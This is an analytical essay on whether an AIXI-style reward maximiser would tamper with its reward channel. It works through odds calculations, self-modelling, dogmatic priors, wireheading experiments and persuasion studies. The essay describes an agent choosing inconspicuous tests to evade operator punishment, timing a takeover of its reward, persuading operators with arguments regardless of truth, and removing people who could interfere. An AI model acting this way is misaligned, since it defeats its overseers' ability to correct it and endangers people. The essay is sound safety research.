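Suppose the agent can see both its own work and the key the operator presses. Under $S$, reward always follows the key. Under $T$, reward follows the quality of the work, but when the key and the work disagree, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault makes reward follow the key instead. If $T$ is ten bits shorter than $S$, it starts with odds of $2^{10}$ to 1 in its favour, or 1,024 to 1.

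The operator now makes 1,000 correct entries. Each time, the key matches the work, and both hypotheses predict the reward with certainty. Each entry multiplies the odds by 1, so they remain at 1,024 to 1, and the perfect record doesn't strengthen the task hypothesis against its rival.

Then the operator accidentally presses the high-reward key for bad work, and the agent receives the high reward. Under $S$, this reward had a probability of 1, and under $T$ it had a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the odds of $T$ over $S$ fall to 1.024 to 1.

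| What the agent has seen | Odds, task to signal | Probability of the signal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 correct entries | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| The same and one slip | 1.024 to 1 | 49.4% |
| The same and two slips | 1 to 977 | 99.9% |

A program in AIXI's equation either prints the right percept or drops out, so a version of $T$ remains after the slip only if it contains an exception for that cycle. Picking out one cycle among a thousand takes about ten bits, so the exception reduces the task hypothesis's weight by the same factor of roughly a thousand.

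The result depends on how firmly $T$ rules out such events. A version that predicted reward would follow the key in half of all disagreements would lose only a factor of two at each slip, but it would include much of what the signal hypothesis claims.

AIXI also learns different things from different kinds of operator mistake. If the operator sincerely takes bad work for good, the resulting reward is evidence against the hypothesis that reward follows good work, but not against the hypothesis that it follows the operator's opinion. If the operator presses the wrong key by accident, the reward is evidence against both hypotheses, because it doesn't match the operator's opinion either. AIXI therefore learns to please the operator from errors of judgement, but slips teach it that this matters only because the operator's opinion affects which key is pressed.

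### When a test is worth its cost

A capable agent can run tests instead of waiting for a slip. The paper in front of the camera is one test. The University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, gives another, in which a camera rewards the agent for human smiles and the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. An agent with an operator could ask the operator to demonstrate the key.

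Whether the agent gains by testing the signal hypothesis depends on how probable the hypothesis is and how many cycles remain. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per cycle, control of the key would earn 1, and testing loses one unit of reward in total. The agent can use what it learns to gain 0.2 in every later cycle if the hypothesis is true, and goes back to work otherwise. With probability $p$ for the hypothesis and $H$ cycles left, the expected gain is $0.2\,pH$, so testing is worthwhile when $0.2\,pH > 1$.

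Before the slip, $p$ is 1/1,025, and the test is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 5,125 cycles left. After the slip, eleven cycles are enough. An agent with 1,000 cycles left would at first expect to gain about 0.2 from the test, which is less than the reward it would give up by testing, but after one slip it would expect to gain about 99.

This is how assumptions 2 and 4 work together. But Cohen says the agent shouldn't bother to test if one hypothesis is a billion times likelier and the agent cares only about the next five rewards. In the interview, he accepts that assumption 4 fails if the agent's horizon is short enough, because an experiment then takes up too much of the time the agent cares about.

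The calculation also assumes that the agent could get control of the key. If it could not, learning that the signal hypothesis is true would not change its actions, so even a test that required very little would be a waste. The experiment is therefore worth running only if the agent already gives some weight to assumption 5.

### Could the prior keep AIXI on the task?

Assumption 3 fails for some agents. On Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the example of a chess program that has encountered only chess. It can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chessboard and that winning brings reward. The alternative explanation is that a computer on a planet simulates chess, and that reward comes when the computer registers a win. This explanation takes far more bits to write down, and the program could hardly test it by making chess moves.

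But a superintelligent agent with an operator is useful because it can act in the wider world, and to do that it already needs a detailed model of people, cameras and computers. Cohen argues that once the agent has such a model, the signal hypothesis adds little complexity. The ten-bit lead in the example may well be too large.

The task hypothesis has to define good work in enough detail to predict the reward for it, while the signal hypothesis has to predict which key the operator will press and needs no further definition of good work.

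A designer could try to enlarge the lead by choosing a universal computer on which the task hypothesis has a very short program. Suppose this gives the hypothesis a lead of 40 bits, or about a trillion to one. By the earlier arithmetic, a test would then be worth running only with more than 5.5 trillion cycles left, or about 174,000 years at one cycle per second. An agent with any ordinary horizon would never run it. This is the best reply to the argument, and it lets the designer exploit AIXI's sensitivity to a badly chosen prior.

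However, the protection doesn't cover the operator's own slips. Each slip still lowers the weight of the task hypothesis by a factor of a thousand, so four of them cancel the 40-bit lead. To build in that lead, the designer would also have to express the task as a program, which the operator was supposed to make unnecessary.

If the agent gave the signal hypothesis zero weight, the slips would not matter. But it would no longer be AIXI, and it could not learn a fact about its surroundings. Cohen expects agents to lose capability if they become convinced of one hypothesis when their past experience fits another equally well.

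One of the podcast's hosts suggested teaching the agent the difference by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this requires another signal, such as a button. The signal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button", which fits the record as well as before but is slightly longer, while the task hypothesis hasn't changed. Cohen thought that moves like this might build up a large bias, and said he would like people to investigate. But for AIXI, the exception adds its few bits only once, no matter how often the operator uses the button. To keep lengthening the signal hypothesis, the operator would have to keep finding new kinds of exception.

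### Could the operator punish experiments?

An operator who notices a test could enter zeros for the next hundred cycles. The agent would lose 80 units of honest reward, so its loss from the test would rise from 1 unit to 81. After one slip, the test would be worthwhile only if at least about 820 cycles remained, instead of eleven. This may be enough to deter an agent with a short horizon, but it makes little difference to one that plans over millions of cycles.

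The operator can also punish only the tests they recognise. They would take a request to see the key demonstrated as curiosity, and an arrangement that makes a slip more likely as an accident. Since AIXI prefers whichever way of getting the same information loses it the least reward, punishing conspicuous experiments gives it a reason to choose inconspicuous ones. Cohen similarly argues that, at later stages, an agent planning for long-term reward would avoid visibly interfering with its reward before it was secure, because it would expect people to switch it off.

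The agent also gets some of the evidence without having to act, because the operator makes mistakes that the agent did nothing to cause. An agent that has learned how keyboards and computers work in general can also infer a good deal about the keyboard and computer that deliver its reward.

### How much the authors claim

Cohen considers the outcome likely in practice but doesn't present it as certain. He thinks the argument moves our uncertainty about the future into the assumptions, where people can examine it. In The Conversation, he and Hutter call their account a rough summary of a deeper discussion and invite technical researchers to design advanced agents that violate the assumptions.

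AIXI's aim of maximizing reward comes from its equation, so it can't understand the reward channel and remain indifferent to it. Some critics object that trained systems needn't pursue reward even if they understand where it comes from, much as a person can know that a drug would be pleasant and still refuse it, but that objection concerns systems whose aims come from training.

A host of the podcast raised a doubt that does apply to AIXI. He wondered whether the ambiguity about reward mattered, since an agent convinced of the task hypothesis might also expect interference and seize control to prevent it. Cohen agreed that such an agent might seek power to make sure things went well. But with the magic box, maximising the true number means making the world as good as possible. And if reward depended on how satisfied a person really was, the agent would have a reason not to take over the world,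 because doing so might leave that person dissatisfied. Under the signal hypothesis, the person's dissatisfaction doesn't lower the agent's reward as long as the right key stays down.

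## Whether AIXI can understand its operator, its wiring and its own end

AIXI's equation separates the agent from its environment, and only actions and percepts pass between them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare the agent to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. A real machine would be part of its environment, which could damage it. AIXI's separation from its environment suggests an objection to the argument about reward tampering. If AIXI can't conceive of itself as a physical thing, perhaps it can't plan against the people and wires connected to it either.

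### What AIXI can and cannot model

If physics is computable, some of AIXI's hypotheses model the operator's brain, the button, the wire and the memory cell that holds the reward before the agent reads it. AIXI can plan to press the button with a robot arm without representing the arm as its own. It only has to predict that a certain output will move the arm and that a high reward will follow.

AIXI can't model its own computation, because its hypotheses are all computable and it is not. The bounded version, AIXI*tl*, is computable but too big to be among the small programs it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a world containing a second AIXI also falls outside AIXI's hypotheses. A human operator falls within them, as long as human brains are computable.

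AIXI can still learn a good deal about the machine it runs on. It could see its casing in a mirror, or receive readings from a scanner that engineers have pointed at its transistors. It could also adapt to some rewiring. Suppose the command for the left arm starts moving the right arm instead. AIXI will believe that it gave the left-arm command, see the right arm move and learn the new connection, because a world with swapped arms is just another computable environment. But AIXI cannot plan for damage to the part that chooses its actions, because it assumes that it will go on choosing by the same equation, and no observation can change that assumption.

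### The anvil problem

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob B examines this gap through a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He draws on Yudkowsky's arguments and adds some of his own. His main example is an AIXI that drops an anvil on its head because it doesn't understand that this would destroy it. If it has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil falls. If it has noticed that grit on its camera lens obscures the view, it might expect smashing the camera to give a clearer one.

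Xia proposes that the operator teach AIXI caution by lowering its reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Rob B replies that this teaches AIXI what the operator thinks is deadly, which doesn't help with dangers the operator overlooks. Small punishments near the edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. And AIXI will learn that the punishments come when the operator's hand is near the reward button, so it has reason to approach the edge again when nobody is watching.

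The last reply applies the signal hypothesis to safety training. Rob B expects that AIXI, given enough time, will correctly conclude that its best policy is to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it, so he doesn't regard AIXI's blindness as a protection for people.

One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on drafts of Rob B's essays argued that AIXI doesn't need a concept of death. For planning purposes, the specialist said, receiving no more observations is much the same as receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward, and AIXI does consider that possibility. An agent with no experience of anvils may well drop one on itself, but so may any learner. A parent who commented on the dialogue made the same point about small children, who survive such mistakes because adults watch them. Another commenter, who had discussed the problem with Hutter, thought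 Hutter's view was that it won't matter in practice, because the agent will form a model of its body by watching itself through its camera as it acts.

Another comment on Rob B's dialogue describes an AIXI that runs on several machines in different cities. Whenever a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer observe or act in that city. It can learn from this that losing machines reduces what it can do, and generalize to the loss of its last machine.

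These replies work for dangers that give some warning or do partial damage first, but they are weaker for dangers that would destroy AIXI the first time it encountered them. AIXI's percepts have never stopped before, so the simplest program that fits them will usually predict more percepts. An uncontained AIXI might well wreck its own computer, perhaps while investigating the wire that carries its reward.

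This weakens the tampering argument only a little. An AIXI that destroys itself early is harmless but useless, so an operator who wants a working agent has to teach it to look after its hardware. Once it has learned that, its blindness no longer hinders it from planning to take the button. The blindness may matter more for self-improvement. Rob B argues that such an agent can't see why changing its hardware would improve its thinking, so it would not set off an intelligence explosion, in which a machine repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. That could hold back a machine with limited computing power, but AIXI already has unlimited computing power.

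### Death as missing probability

AIXI's formalism can represent something like death, contrary to Rob B's claim that Hutter defined the agent so that it can't conclude it will die. Some programs print a number of percepts and then run for ever without printing another. These programs remain in AIXI's prior, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than one. If programs with 90 per cent of the remaining weight print another percept and the others never do, 10 per cent of the probability is missing.

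Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies. After history $h$ and action $a$, this is

$$L_\xi(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $\xi$ is AIXI's weighted mixture of all its hypotheses, and $e$ runs over the possible percepts. Without a new percept the agent can't act again, so the interaction is over. A program that stops producing percepts adds no further reward to the expected total. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore values every policy exactly as if death were a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Their version of the equation counts the rewards received before the percepts stop, whereas Hutter's one-line version leaves out any program that stops producing percepts before cycle $m$, along with its earlier rewards.

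An outcome worth 0 can be good or bad, depending on the other rewards. Suppose that working earns 0.6 in each of ten cycles, and that dropping the anvil kills the agent at once. Working is worth 6 and dropping the anvil is worth 0, so the agent works. Now the operator subtracts 1 from every reward, so they lie between −1 and 0. Working is now worth −4, but dropping the anvil is still worth 0, so the agent drops it. Such a shift normally makes no difference to an agent with a fixed lifetime, because every plan loses the same amount. Here, dropping the anvil loses nothing, because a dead agent receives no rewards.

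Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. With the usual rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst thing that can happen to the agent, so it has a reason to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, since the agent would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself further. They also acknowledge that a suicidal agent is dangerous in its own right and that giving it a fairly safe way to end itself would be hard.

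AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, which is misleading. Suppose it starts with even odds between a safe world and an otherwise identical world that kills it with a probability of 10 per cent in every cycle. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9, so after fifty cycles the probability of that world is about 0.5 per cent. Only AIXI's death would be evidence for the dangerous world, and it can't learn from that. As it survives more cycles, its estimate of the risk in what it is doing goes to zero, whatever the true risk. But surviving its routine doesn't teach it that jumping off a cliff is safe, so it can estimate almost no risk in the routine and still avoid jumping.

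In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should count as death. They know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop printing when the agent is in danger. A program that stops printing may just be a poor predictor, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They study a pessimistic rule for acting under that ignorance, in which the agent assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

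If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 in every cycle, and the two readings agree. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is a reward of −1 in every cycle, so the agent does not drop the anvil on itself.

| Plan over ten cycles | Rewards 0 to 1, either reading | Rewards −1 to 0, silence as death | Rewards −1 to 0, worst case assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
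| Keep working | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Drop the anvil | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The pessimistic rule can also make an agent take more risks. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward counts one half, and each later one counts half as much as the one before. If the end of the interaction is treated as death, with zero reward from then on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. But the lowest possible reward in this world is 1, so the pessimistic rule assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the interaction ends, which makes the risky policy worth 4/3.

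Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance. A third option is to ignore the silent programs and rescale the other probabilities to add up to one. An agent that did this would never expect its percepts to end, which brings back the anvil problem. The suicidal agent therefore arises under only one reading of the mathematics, whereas an agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1 prefers to survive under both the death reading and the pessimistic one.

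### Simulated agents with parts inside the world

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) studies agents that can alter some of their own parts, such as the code that computes their reward. Its experiments used AIXIjs, an open-source simulator with a computable approximation of AIXI that plans by sampling possible futures. The agent moved around square grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 tiles. It lost a little reward for moving and more for bumping into walls. Standing on a dispenser tile gave a high reward with a fixed probability. The agent knew the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's position.

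The grid also had a blue tile that altered part of the agent when the agent stepped on it. The researchers tried four versions.

| What the blue tile alters | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | The agent receives the largest usable number, about 10¹⁶ |
| The reward function | Every state earns the maximum reward |
| The observations | The agent sees rewarding tiles all around it |
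| The observation function | Every tile looks like a rewarding one |

The last two changes benefit the agent only if its reward is computed from what it observes. If the reward depends directly on the true state of the grid, false observations don't increase it, and the researchers predict from their causal diagrams that the agent will have no reason to seek them.

The agents chose to tamper in all four versions. Those with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but agents tampered consistently once the planner looked far enough ahead. The researchers also describe, but did not simulate, agents that are rewarded for what they believe about the world and might edit those beliefs or the routine that updates them.

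The experiments test planning more than learning, because the agent had a map from the start. The payoff of 10¹⁶ also makes the decision easy, and the number of runs is not reported. The experiments do show that a planner of this type takes a tampering route when its model includes one and its horizon is long enough to reach it.

Majha and colleagues classify Hutter's original AIXI as an agent that can't influence its own reward signal. This is true of rewards it has already received, since nothing in the equation lets AIXI rewrite a past percept. But AIXI can still influence the next reward through the button, the wire or the operator, so the original agent can tamper with its reward without a blue tile inside itself.

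### Versions of AIXI that can model themselves

AIXI's blindness might still offer some reassurance about more realistic agents if researchers could not remove the feature that causes it. Several proposals try to remove that feature, and Wyeth and Hutter review how far they succeed.

The most direct change is to let one set of hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and test it on a simple world where the percept always repeats the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. But an adversary has to choose those sequences, and the agent might never produce one itself. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, joint AIXI learns every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions it takes. Nobody has proved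 this for environments that involve chance.

In Reflective AIXI, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the programs in AIXI's hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. The agent can then model itself and other agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle by successive guesses. Self-AIXI, a related agent, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and learns about both.

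None of these changes alters the agent's goal. Joint and reflective AIXI still choose the actions they expect to bring the most reward, so a better model of themselves would help them protect the machine they run on and avoid wrecking it while they tamper. The objection from blindness is therefore weakest for the more realistic versions. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

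### How much depends on the prior

AIXI's prior also limits what anyone can say about it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a designer can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy by choosing a suitable version of the universal computer that defines this prior.

Leike and Hutter build what they call a dogmatic prior from a policy $\pi$ and an imaginary world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent departs from $\pi$, this world gives a reward of 0 forever. Suppose the prior gives this world a hundred times the weight of all the ordinary hypotheses together, and that values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Departing from $\pi$ can then be worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never finds out that the imaginary world isn't real,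 because that world and the ordinary hypotheses make the same predictions until the agent departs from $\pi$.

In Rob B's dialogue, Xia similarly proposes putting AIXI in a simulated hell when it is first created so that it fears going back. Rob B doubts that such a fear would hold, since AIXI might test it or extend it to harmless things. With a dogmatic prior, however, a fear can be strong enough to stop a perfectly rational agent from ever testing it. Adding about seven bits to each ordinary hypothesis is enough to give the threat a hundred times their weight.

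A designer might therefore choose a policy $\pi$ that does the work and leaves the reward channel alone. Unlike a head start for the task hypothesis, this protection would survive the operator's slips, because a slip is no evidence against a world that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$. But $\pi$ has to specify an action for every history, and a designer who could write such a program could run it directly instead of using AIXI. Threatening the agent only for tampering would require a program that recognises every form of tampering.

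The same construction works for bad policies, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter also describe a prior under which all policies are equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. Whether AIXI will seize the button or leave it alone therefore depends on the prior as well as the equation.

Leike and Hutter say that the universal computers behind these priors should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that the chosen computer and a standard one can each simulate the other with a short program, but we would then have to choose the standard computer. Cohen and colleagues' third assumption rules out a large bias against the signal hypothesis, so their conclusion does not apply to an AIXI whose designer has built in such a bias.

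## When securing the reward pays, and why it endangers people

Suppose AIXI has an ordinary prior, with no built-in threat to deter it, and has concluded from experience that its reward depends on which key the operator presses. It then has two ways to get more reward than honest work would bring. It can get the operator to press the high-reward key more often, or it can alter the reward channel so that a high number arrives whichever key the operator presses.

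In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tim Tyler, who writes about machine intelligence, compares an agent securing its reward to people getting money. Society pays people to do useful work, but some rob banks or print counterfeit notes instead. A robber threatens the people who hand out the money, as an agent might threaten its operator, while a forger bypasses them. Tyler observes that such people are usually a minority because of countermeasures such as policing, but policing works on people who are weaker than the police.

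### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

In his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter compared reward hacking with hard drugs (pp. 238–239) and called the manipulation of human teachers a general sociological problem that successful AI will cause. He was more hopeful about the reward channel, because an agent whose reward serves its survival would harm its own long-term prospects by hacking it.

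Suppose AIXI controls a robot that earns 0.7 units of reward per cycle by keeping its battery charged and expects to last 10,000 cycles. If it jams the battery gauge at "full" and never recharges, it earns 1 per cycle until the battery dies after, say, 100 cycles. AIXI would reject this option, as Hutter expected, because it earns 100 units instead of 7,000. But it could also jam the gauge and keep recharging by the clock, which earns close to 10,000. Unlike a drug, which damages the user's health and judgement, a jammed gauge leaves AIXI's planning and other senses intact.

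People also have a reason to refuse drugs, and AIXI has no equivalent reason to leave its reward channel alone. Muehlhauser and Hibbard explain in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014) that most of us avoid drugs because we foresee that addiction would change our motives in ways that are bad by our current preferences. Dai made a similar point about machines. A machine built to make paperclips can predict whether rewriting its own goal would lead to more paperclips, and will find that it would not. AIXI has no such goal. It evaluates actions only by how much reward it expects to follow, and it would expect a great deal from seizing the channel.

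Tyler had also rejected the comparison with drugs, and Dai agreed with him. Tyler added that if pure reward learners in general cause the sociological problem Hutter described, this shows why nobody should build them. Dai recalled putting the argument to Hutter in 2002 and receiving no answer.

In his 2012 survey, Hutter left the matter more open. He still thought AIXI would probably not take drugs, because dying from them would leave it little long-term reward, but he referred readers to a 2011 result that supports the opposite answer. He also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher, but did not say that AIXI would probably avoid it, and he described many such questions as "essentially unexplored".

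Around that time, people disputed what Hutter had said in private. Yudkowsky had written that discussions with staff of his institute led Hutter to realise that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. When an acquaintance asked Hutter about this, he replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." The acquaintance had also asked Carl Shulman for a source. Shulman remembered overhearing a conversation that began with pushback and ended in agreement, but Yudkowsky was talking to Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, rather than Hutter. Yudkowsky suggested that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions and then need convincing again, but he accepted that he might have misremembered and wanted the denial made public. Both accounts rest on memory, so the episode is not evidence that Hutter ever conceded the point.

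Hutter's publications are a better guide to how his view developed. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018), Everitt and Hutter classify the ways a reward learner can come to work against its makers' wishes and describe remedies for each. Four years later, Hutter co-wrote the argument that an advanced agent would probably intervene in the provision of its reward. That argument is much closer to Yudkowsky's claim than the comparison with drugs was, though it depends on six assumptions.

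### When a takeover pays

Suppose honest work earns 0.8 at every step. An attempt to take over the reward succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent then receives 1 at every step for ever. If the attempt fails, the operator cuts the agent off and it receives 0 for ever. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a constant reward of 1 is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the attempt pays when

$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma}>\frac{0.8}{1-\gamma}$$

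which means when $p$ exceeds 0.8. With $\gamma=0.99$, honest work is worth 80 and the attempt is worth $100p$.

The operator may also end the agent's reward for reasons that have nothing to do with its conduct. The money may run out, or a newer machine may take over the work. Suppose this happens with probability 0.01 after each step. The weight of each later reward from honest work then shrinks by a factor of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 per step, and honest work is worth

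$$\frac{0.8}{1-0.9801}\approx 40.2$$

A successful takeover is still worth 100, because the seized reward no longer depends on the operator. The threshold therefore falls to 40.2/100, or about 0.40.

An agent that puts its chances of a successful takeover at 39 per cent works honestly, but at 41 per cent it prefers the takeover, even though its aim hasn't changed. The operator can't tell when the agent is nearing this threshold, because it works just as diligently at 5 per cent as at 39. Yudkowsky's selfish AI, which cooperated while it was young, makes the same calculation.

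An agent above the threshold may still wait before trying to secure its reward. Suppose it could succeed today with probability 0.5 but expects to reach 0.9 after learning more. Trying now is worth 50, while working honestly for 20 steps and then trying is worth about 73.5, so it waits. It would wait up to 80 steps for this improvement. With a longer wait, the delay and the risk of losing its reward in the meantime outweigh the better odds.

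The threshold is higher when the operator is more generous or less likely to cut off an honest agent, because the agent then has more to lose. The table gives the chance of success above which a takeover increases the agent's expected reward, again with $\gamma=0.99$.

| Reward for honest work | No risk of a cut-off | Risk of 0.1% a step | Risk of 1% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
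| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

With a 1 per cent risk, even an operator who always gives the maximum reward can't raise the threshold above about 0.50. That operator has also stopped teaching the agent, since good and bad work now receive the same reward. For the agent never to gain from a takeover, the operator would have to give full reward for everything and be unable ever to stop, and would then no longer control anything.

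Cutting off the agent only for misconduct would help, because the agent would then lose reward for a failed takeover but not for honest work. But the calculation already assumes that the agent loses all its future reward whenever a takeover fails. If the operator notices only one failed attempt in ten, and the agent otherwise goes back to earning 0.8, the chance of success above which a takeover pays drops from 0.80 to about 0.29, assuming no other risk of a cut-off.

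Patience lowers it too. With $\gamma=0.999$ and a 1 per cent risk, a takeover pays at a chance of about 0.07. (A short horizon has the opposite effect, which is why some designs impose one.)

Nobody knows what chance a real agent would give itself, so these figures show only the direction of each factor's effect. Cohen's sixth assumption is that a far more capable agent usually wins a contest that it can win. If so, $p$ should approach 1 as the agent's abilities grow, and high reward and the threat of a cut-off would delay the takeover without preventing it.

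### Persuading the operator

AIXI would try persuasion at much lower odds of success than force, because it loses little reward if persuasion fails. The operator relies on AIXI's explanations to judge its work and can't treat every argument for a higher reward as an attack. If an argument has a 10 per cent chance of raising the reward from 0.8 to 0.9 and no other effect, AIXI raises its expected reward by making it. AIXI would pick whichever argument works best on this particular operator, whether or not it is true.

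Experiments with current AI systems give some idea of how well this could work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either a human or an AI assigned to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

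| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above the comparison group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

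Forty-three debaters faced the AI that had beaten them again after about eight hours of coaching with it, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers held it to a debater's length and speed, about 55 words per message after a minute and a half. Without that limit, it wrote nearly 300 words in under a second.

The limit cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied. This is worrying for an operator who has to reward true explanations but not false ones.

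The AI's advantage extended to persuading people to give away small sums of money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, while an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for an operator, who enters the reward soon after the conversation and talks to the agent again the next day. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

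The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about topics in which they had little stake, and an operator who knows what the agent stands to gain would presumably be warier. The operator could also cap the length and speed of the agent's messages. In the experiment, those caps made the AI only as persuasive as coached debaters, but a more capable agent might do better with the same 55 words. The researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, so the results show ability rather than inclination. AIXI would also have a motive, because persuading the operator brings reward.

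### Why the agent would keep guarding the reward

The takeover calculation assumed that a seized reward lasts for ever, but it lasts only if nobody takes it back and nothing breaks. Suppose people or accidents end it with probability $h$ at each step. It is then worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h)}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, this comes to about 50 if $h$ is 1 per cent, 91 if it is 0.1 per cent and 99 if it is 0.01 per cent. AIXI can't get a reward above 1 at any step, but it can raise its expected total by making an interruption less likely.

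Each further reduction in risk gains the agent less. But an agent that holds its own reward button gets a reward of 1 whatever else it does, so it gives up almost nothing by guarding the button, unlike a worker who loses a day's pay by spending the day building a fence. The agent therefore has reason to pursue even very small reductions in risk, unless the precautions are themselves risky.

Some of these precautions would not harm people, such as deflecting an asteroid about to strike AIXI's computer. But people can repair the wire or cut the power, so they also put the reward at risk. In Rob B's dialogue, AIXI suspects that the punishments for going near the cliff would stop if the operator's hands were gone. Dai argued that a superintelligent agent that had seized its reward would want to protect that reward from outside interference. As far as he could see, it could be sure of this only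 by leaving no agents around that were not aligned with it.

### Would a tampering agent be harmless?

The obvious objection is that an agent with a permanent maximum reward would do nothing but enjoy it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard recall experiments from the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains, even to the exclusion of eating. If AIXI behaved like that, someone could switch it off.

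Unlike the rats, which didn't plan for the day when hunger would stop them from pressing the lever, AIXI plans over its whole horizon, so it would look after whatever keeps the reward coming. Tyler points out that heroin addicts, who have short-circuited their pleasure centres, still need cash, and that this can lead to crime and violence.

In a subtler version of the objection, the agent tampers with its own evaluations so that every action appears to have the highest possible value. It then has no basis for choosing between actions and stops planning. A clumsy agent might do this by accident, but AIXI has no reason to do it on purpose, because it would judge the change by its present equation. That equation counts the rewards AIXI will receive, which false estimates don't increase.

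In 2012, Hutter referred his readers to a more formal test of the objection. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau (2011), studied four ideal agents, all patterned on AIXI, that could use a "delusion box". Every observation passes through the box before it reaches the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can change the observation. At first the box changes nothing.

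| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal seeker | Observations that show a goal achieved | Produces such observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its observations | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Avoids constant use of it |

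AIXI is a reward learner. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, even if the attempt earns nothing in a world without a box. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

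$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

Securing the reward starts to pay at a probability of about 0.83 if honest work earns a reward of 0.8, and at about 0.67 if it earns 0.5. The agent may well start sooner, because both estimates are biased against the box.

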